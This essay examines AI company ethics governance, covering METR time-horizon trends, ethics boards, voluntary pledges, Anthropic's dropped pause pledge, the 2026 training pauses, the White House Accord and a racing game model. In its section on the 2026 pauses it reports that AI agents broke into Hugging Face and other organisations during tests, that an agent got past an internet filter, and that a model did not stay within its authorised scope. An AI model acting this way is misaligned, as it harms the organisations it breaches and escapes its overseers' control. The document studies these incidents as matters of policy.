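The usual measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the AI works on its own.

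METR (2026) estimated that this horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. Progress has been faster recently. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. The AI company Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). But METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached that level by spring 2026.

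METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

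The trend in AI time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples are also not equally impressive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

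Progress on real work may be slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly than METR's chart implies. However, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

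The comparison with values holds whichever estimate is right. Kiley and Vaisey found very little lasting change in Americans' attitudes over four years. In the same period, task length would double 12 times at the four-month rate and about seven times at the 196-day rate. Even if the length of real tasks doubled only once a year, it would grow 16-fold. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue, but a curriculum that needs 42 years to produce a majority is too slow at any of them.

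A law can change behavior quickly, but only once it is in force. British drivers changed their habits soon after the seat-belt law took effect, but that law took 24 years to arrive, and the pacing problem suggests that legislators will be late on AI too. This delay is a reason to start on the law now, and what happened in Massachusetts is a reason to explain it to the public at the same time.

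## How have ethics principles, boards and voluntary pledges worked in AI companies?

While legislators were slow to regulate AI, companies made their own rules. They published principles, appointed ethics boards, hired ethics staff and signed pledges. They have been doing this for about ten years, and outsiders know about it from company announcements, departing employees, reporters and a few academic studies.

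### Principles, boards and teams

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) counted 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, most published since 2016. Transparency came up in 73 of them and fairness in 68, but no principle came up in all 84, and the documents differed on what the words meant. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) cites a collection of 36 prominent documents, including two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green calls such ethics vague and toothless. For example, an engineer could agree with one company's principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and still not know whether to sell a widow a copy of her husband's voice.

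Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract for software that analyses drone footage. The principles included a promise not to design AI for weapons. In March 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council of eight members, including De Kai, that would meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The council failed over whose values should be represented, so its failure doesn't show how well it would have advised the company. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Google had removed its promise about weapons.

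Timnit Gebru's job co-leading Google's Ethical AI team ended in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with colleagues on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions for staying, and Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter supporting her. Both sides' emails became public, so the sequence of events is fairly clear, but the motive is not.

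OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged to spend the next four years putting 20% of the computing power it had secured by then towards a new effort led by its Superalignment team. The team was set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and said that other groups would continue its work. Fortune, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised computing power, which can't be confirmed without OpenAI's internal records.

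### What ethics staff and product managers report

These cases became public because they ended badly, so they may not be typical. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied more ordinary working days by interviewing 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Coworkers usually welcomed the ethics staff and agreed with their aims, but the staff had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion.

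Launch dates were the main obstacle. Product teams tended to consult ethics staff late, after the model was trained, when a change would delay the release. Companies also judged employees by figures such as revenue and monthly users. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and in his time there he never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade colleagues, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

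Some staff found ways around this. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told teams she had come to help them make a better product. Others felt exposed. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

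Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a label, because ethics staff sometimes got products changed. Their success depended on who was on the product team and who owed whom a favour. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements, so the worst and best experiences could both be missing.

The ethics staff saw product managers as the people with the power to decide. Product managers disagree, according to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 of them and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers said they upheld standards that more senior people set, and some assumed that another team had already checked for ethical problems. One said that promotion depended on releasing products. An engineer who takes her worry about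 a consent check to her manager may therefore be talking to someone who also feels unable to stop the release.

About 80% of those surveyed said they had taken at least one step towards responsible use of AI. Steps that took less effort were more common: 47% had considered data privacy, but only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. People whose organisations had principles, policies or committed leaders were more likely to report each step.

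According to the study's summary, such conditions make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. If 5 in 100 people without a company policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95. Odds 14.4 times as high correspond to about 43 in 100 people, nearly nine times as many. That would still be a large difference, but a survey at one point in time can't show that the policy caused it. Companies that already test their systems may be the ones that write policies.

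### From "ethics" to "safety"

AI companies' public statements are easier to study than their internal politics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025 and counted how often certain words appeared each year. They counted related forms, such as "safe" and "safety", together, and read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

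| Word group | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 37 | 40 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in their text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, often in papers OpenAI had written with outside academics.

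Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and alignment, which they call ethics washing. The counts do not fully support this, because the table gives raw totals and some of the growth may only mean that OpenAI published more. Ethics was also rarely mentioned from the start, so it is hard to say that safety replaced it. Some early uses of "safety" were purely technical, such as the name of a software package released in 2019.

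A change of vocabulary could still matter. A company that talks about safety will probably hire people to test whether a model can help make a weapon, but it may not hire anyone to study who loses a job because of the model. The researchers leave it to future work to determine whether OpenAI behaved better or worse as its language changed.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which were specific enough for outsiders to score. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and labeling AI-generated audio and images.

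Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53%.

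| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. They did poorly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. No company scored on helping citizens understand AI's nature, abilities and limits, although governments repeatedly recommend this kind of public education.

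The scores are only a rough guide to behaviour. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would get a zero, though there are good security reasons not to disclose this. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling sound and pictures was 92%, but half of the companies had no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks. The average among the eight companies that had such models was 84%. Labels might help a bank or a phone company recognise a cloned voice, but not one made with tools from a company that hadn't signed a pledge.

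It is also unclear from the scores whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House never set up a way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges name a specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, and that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months.

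### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most ambitious promise of any AI company in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would have to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

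Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have had real effects for more than two years. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter level of safeguards for relevant models, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies adopted similar policies, and the idea later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

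On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. It also turned the strictest security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its nonbinding safety goals. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally.

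In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- *Unclear thresholds.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests were also too weak to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- *Little government action.* Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to act, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
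- *Measures that no company can take alone.* It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition was behind much of this. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean stopping work.

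People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The first version contained a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which the second widened to cover any rival about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls being told by Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

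The written policy supports Karnofsky, but the critics have a fair complaint, because people who chose to trust or work for Anthropic may have relied on what its staff told them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also observe that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. The company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must submit its reports to outside review only in narrow circumstances.

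### The pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

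The table's August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and its September entries come from the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

| Made public | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
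| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | The three breaches |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

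Accounts of the third case differ. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

These cases are the best evidence that a company can restrain itself without a law requiring it. The shelved release is especially strong evidence because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model, and gave up income from a new product, at least for a time. This counts against the view that voluntary safety measures are only for show.

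Concern for other people is one explanation. Both companies employ many people who worry about dangerous AI, and some of them presumably argued for stopping. Anthropic's formal pledge cannot explain its pause, because the company had dropped the pledge in February. If ethics influenced that decision, it did so through the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

But the same decisions would also have protected the companies' reputations. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so the attack was already news when OpenAI was deciding what to do about it. Another public failure by a new model would have been embarrassing.

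Fear of liability is just as plausible. Breaking into another company's computers is usually a crime, and the victims can sue. A company that released an agent after its own tests had shown it exceeding its authority would have a weak defence if the agent then harmed a customer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating the large AI companies. One of its officials confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

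AI companies faced political pressure in both directions. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", which gave a company that wanted only to please the White House little reason to slow down.

A simpler commercial reason may also apply. An agent that does things its user never authorised is a faulty product, and business customers will hesitate to give it their passwords. The ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study used this argument when she offered to help teams make a better product.

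Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these motives mattered, because all of them were reasons for the same decision. To separate ethics from the other motives, they would need a case in which safety conflicted with profit and the company faced no publicity or legal risk. Outsiders are least likely to hear about such cases. Nobody outside the companies knows how often managers have released a model after a test raised a similar worry. Outsiders also don't know how much the pauses cost, since a company can use idle computers for something else. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators could answer some of these questions if the companies let them see rejected warnings and publish what they find.

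### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped. One clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

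The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks it independently. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems. This could help with a weakness that Ali and colleagues found, because ethics and safety staff could reach the board without going through the manager of a delayed product.

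The AI Responsibility Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The accord's one-page text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

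The Accord follows Wang and colleagues' advice more closely than the 2023 commitments did by providing for an outside check, but it is not much more precise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company's auditor might spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave while another's reads the company's paperwork. The auditors report to the company's board, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that the public could check.

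Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, considers the audits a "giant loophole" in the deal (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*), though she has a commercial interest because her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

A separate federal scheme is even harder to judge from outside. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. On 9 September a coalition of advocates objected to a confidential process and asked him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

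Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make the promises easier to check than most of the 2023 promises. However, the auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the White House statement mentions no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

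## Why did ethics governance fall short, and does that count against values?

Like the White House accord, most earlier pledges carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Many critics think this lack of enforcement explains why ethics governance fell short. Others blame vague principles, competition, or the character of the people in charge. Which explanation is right matters for the values-first view, because some suggest that values can do little, while others suggest that companies did not have enough of them.

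### Why principles worked better in medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. By then, the many sets of AI principles had converged on a few ideas that closely resembled the established principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that they would not work as well in AI, because AI development lacked four things that medicine has:

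- *Common aims and fiduciary duties.* A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe one to their patients, but the main duty of an AI company and its employees is to shareholders. A woman whose voice a criminal copies isn't even a customer of the company that made the tool.
- *Professional history and norms.* Doctors have spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, and they have often revised their standards after abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields with different norms, and may never see the people their work harms.
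- *Proven methods for turning principles into practice.* Doctors rarely reason directly from a principle such as respect for autonomy. They follow precedents and hospital policies, and ethics committees assess the difficult cases. Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities.
- *Legal and professional accountability.* A negligent doctor can lose her licence and face a malpractice suit. The ACM can only expel a member, who can then carry on writing software.

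The evidence is strongest for accountability. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The comparison with medicine can't by itself show that accountability matters, because medicine also differs from AI development in the other three ways.

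Medicine's history also suggests that principles need enforcement. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated so they could observe the disease. The study began in 1932 and continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the press exposed the study.

### What has changed since 2019

Methods have probably changed the most. Frontier developers now test models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. These methods suit safety better than fairness, which philosophers call an essentially contested concept because reasonable people can disagree about what it requires. Safety tests can still be inconclusive, as Anthropic found when it tried to measure biological risk.

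Legal accountability has grown too, through the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. But these laws apply to companies, and in most countries an engineer still needs no licence to build a powerful AI system. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police.

Professional norms are harder to judge. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had not yet had a transformative moment comparable to those in medicine. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may turn out to be one, but after only a few months it is too soon to tell.

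Common aims have changed the least. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the victim of a cloned voice cannot.

### Useless, or an escape from regulation?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. One meaningless principle he cites is a declaration from Montreal that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. AI may help people communicate and trade, but it also adds to carbon emissions that harm other species, and the principle gives no guidance on how to weigh those benefits against the harm. By "isolated" he means that the technology industry and the universities that supply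 its engineers largely ignore ethics. He cites interviews at five companies where every participant considered ethics important, but none said that their AI development took it into account. He calls the principles toothless because breaking them carries no penalty.

Munn's most serious charge is that work on principles is dangerous because it takes money and expertise away from more effective work. He gives no figures, and the survey by Smith and colleagues, which linked company policies with more testing, suggests the opposite is possible. The claim about universities may also be out of date, at least in the United States, since *Technology Ethics in Action* mentions a list of more than 300 courses on technology ethics. Still, these courses may have little effect on what engineers do at work.

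Munn prefers measurable improvements backed by audits, fines and lawsuits. For example, if a facial analysis system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, developers could add more dark-skinned faces to its data. This is good advice, but it also depends on values, since somebody has to see the difference in error rates as unjust.

Another criticism, made by Wagner (2018) in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, is that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation, which appealed to governments that were unable or unwilling to regulate. He describes a conference where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

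Wagner doesn't reject ethics as such. He sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

1. Outsiders whom the technology affects take part early and regularly.
2. Someone independent of the company oversees it.
3. The company explains how it reached its decisions.
4. It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify the choice of them.
5. The commitment does not replace fundamental rights.
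6. The company states what happens if the commitment conflicts with the law.

A consent policy that a voice-cloning company wrote, checked and could rewrite on its own would fail at least the first two.

There is some evidence that people used ethics to avoid regulation. In 2018, the House of Lords recommended a code instead of AI-specific legislation. *Technology Ethics in Action* quotes Javier Ruiz, a digital rights campaigner, as saying that much of the debate on data ethics was really about how to avoid regulation. This does not prove that legislators would otherwise have acted sooner.

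### Competition as a game

Even sincere companies may find it hard to act on their principles if their rivals don't. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two companies each choose to be cautious or to race. Each earns 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and its cautious rival earns 0. Racing also has a moral cost, *c*, which is the profit a company's managers would give up to avoid doing something they think is wrong. The table shows a company's payoff from each choice after subtracting this cost.

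| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

If the rival is cautious, caution is better when 3 is more than 5 − *c*, which means that *c* must be above 2. If the rival races, caution is better when 0 is more than 1 − *c*, so *c* only has to be above 1. This gives three cases:

- *Above 2*, a company does best to be cautious whatever its rival does.
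- *Between 1 and 2*, its best choice is the opposite of its rival's, so one company is likely to race while the other holds back.
- *Below 1*, it does best to race whatever its rival does. Both companies race and earn 1, although both would have preferred to be cautious and earn 3.

The last case is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position. In this case, ethics can fail even when everyone is sincere. Managers with a moral cost of 0.9 would give up almost a third of the profit from mutual caution to avoid racing, yet they behave exactly like managers with no conscience.

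Conscience also restrains only the companies that have it. If one company has a moral cost of 3 and its rival has none, the first is cautious and earns 0 while the second races and earns 5. Something similar may have happened with American military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were then negotiating to take up the arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

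A fine lowers the payoff from racing in the game, just as a conscience does, but it applies to every company the regulator can reach. If racing always drew a fine of 2.5, caution would be the best choice for both companies even if neither had a conscience. They would each earn 3 instead of 1, and neither would pay the fine. Companies can therefore have a selfish reason to want regulation. If the regulator caught only one case of racing in four, however, the fine would have to be above 8.

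Hagendorff warns that fines can backfire when people stop seeing a decision as ethical and treat the fine as a price. He cites a study of Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres began fining them for it. In the game, a company with a moral cost of 2.5 is always cautious. If a fine of 0.5 replaced that moral cost instead of adding to it, the company would start to race, so a small fine could be worse than none.

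The game leaves out some ways companies might restrain themselves. If they face the same choice every year, each can promise to be cautious as long as the other is, and to race forever once the other races. With these numbers, such promises can keep both cautious without a fine or a conscience, provided both value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and most AI development is secret. The reward for racing may also be smaller than 5 if a dangerous model would embarrass its maker, as OpenAI may have feared with GPT-6.1 Astra.

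### Bietti's defence of ethics

Some critics concluded that they should stop talking about ethics and talk about law or justice instead. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls this "ethics bashing". She agrees that people have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, but she thinks it is a mistake to reject moral thinking because companies misuse it.

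In the later version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she identifies three errors that critics make. They treat law and ethics as alternatives, although people write and interpret laws on the basis of moral commitments. They confuse ethics with the self-interested politics of the companies that use the word. They also contrast ethics with social justice, although any serious ethics has to include justice.

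Bietti's argument about law relies on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who denied that law and morality can be separated. Legal positivists disagree and hold that an immoral law can be valid. But a positivist can accept that legislators need moral reasons to choose one law over another, so Bietti's conclusion doesn't depend on Dworkin being right.

Bietti then uses moral philosophy to criticise the companies, arguing that their ethics work usually does little good because the company decides which questions its ethicists can ask. For example, an ethics board may recommend making facial recognition equally accurate for Black and white people, but not be free to ask whether the police should use it at all. The work also loses much of its value as moral inquiry if the ethicists can't question what their employer wants. Even when it does some good, it can mislead the public about how much the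 company has changed. Bietti concludes that morality itself requires effective laws and outside checks.

One of Bietti's examples supports this. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements soon after. Bietti attributes IBM's decision to political pressure after the police killing of George Floyd, not to its internal ethics process. The protesters were making a moral demand from outside that process.

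Enforcement does not make values unnecessary either. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021) use the term "law washing" for cases where legal force does nothing to prevent unethical uses of AI. Their example is President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, which was binding on federal agencies but which the government then used to promote deregulation.

### Were virtues the missing part?

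Hagendorff's conclusion is almost the opposite of Mittelstadt's. He agrees that principles failed, but thinks a major reason was that companies relied on rules and neglected character. Each of his four basic virtues is supposed to produce the behaviour that several principles demand. For example, an honest engineer would disclose a model's faults and a just one would look for unfair results, even without principles of transparency and fairness.

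This explanation is difficult to test, because whenever a principle fails, someone can say that the people involved lacked the matching virtue. A fair test would compare companies that face similar competition but differ in the character of their staff, and Hagendorff doesn't make this comparison. He also admits that economic pressure can override ethical intentions. In the game, training in virtue raises *c*, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 changes nothing.

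His practical advice depends less on character than his theory does. He recommends reducing time pressure, appointing managers who set a good example and welcoming outside criticism. Managers make most of these decisions, and a company racing its competitors may feel unable to give its engineers more time. Mittelstadt similarly argued that AI ethics should address businesses as well as individuals. He thought it unacceptable that people's vital interests depend on developers' personal convictions, since an employee who acts on such convictions often suffers serious consequences.

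Medicine gives some support to both values education and regulation. Medical schools teach future doctors about good conduct, and medical boards can punish doctors who ignore it, so it would be hard to use the success of medical ethics as an argument for either approach alone.

### How European principles became law

The European Union is the best example of principles leading to regulation. In 2018 the European Commission planned ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner objected that the Charter was already binding, so it made little sense to turn its rights into voluntary commitments. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them. Wagner inferred that the principles would become binding only if companies violated them often enough.

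The Commission asked an expert group that included company representatives to write the guidelines. The group spent months discussing "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow. According to an account quoted in *Technology Ethics in Action*, corporate members then insisted that the phrase not appear anywhere in the document. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the April 2019 guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague" (quoted in Munn).

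Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its preamble cites the seven principles in the 2019 guidelines, and the Act turns several of them into legal duties. For example, the principle of human oversight became a requirement that people be able to supervise a high-risk system and stop it. The Act also restored some of the red lines. Metzinger had wanted to rule out AI systems that governments use to score their citizens, and the Act bans social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

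Wagner was right that the guidelines alone gave nobody enforceable rights, but in this case ethics did not prevent regulation. The guidelines may have helped by giving legislators a vocabulary and a list of concerns to start from, though the EU might have passed a similar law without them. The result is not secure, however, because many of the law's duties for high-risk systems had still not taken effect in 2026.

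### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, AI company employees tried more directly to turn their values into public policy. A week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, they published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

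CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Despite the headline, Nolan describes the letter as a request for the means to slow AI down if this ever becomes necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the letter. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to prepare now because they may be unable to coordinate later.

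The request makes sense in the two-company game. People whose moral cost is below 1 would race if left to compete, but they could still want a rule that made everyone cautious. The letter is therefore some evidence that people in AI companies have values they cannot act on alone.

It isn't proof of conscience, because the same rule would raise both companies' earnings from 1 to 3, and a leading company might also welcome limits on its rivals. Signing was probably less risky for employees whose chief executive had signed. The letter also had limited political effect at first, since two months later the White House announced a voluntary accord instead of a law.

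### What kind of failure it was

Ethics governance fell short as a way for competing companies to restrain themselves without enforcement. The evidence is about ten years of principles, boards and pledges, mostly involving adults whose employers wanted them to release products. Moral education of a whole society would reach different people and start much earlier, so the record of AI companies is little evidence of whether it would work, just as a failed corporate code of conduct is little evidence of whether parents can teach their children honesty.

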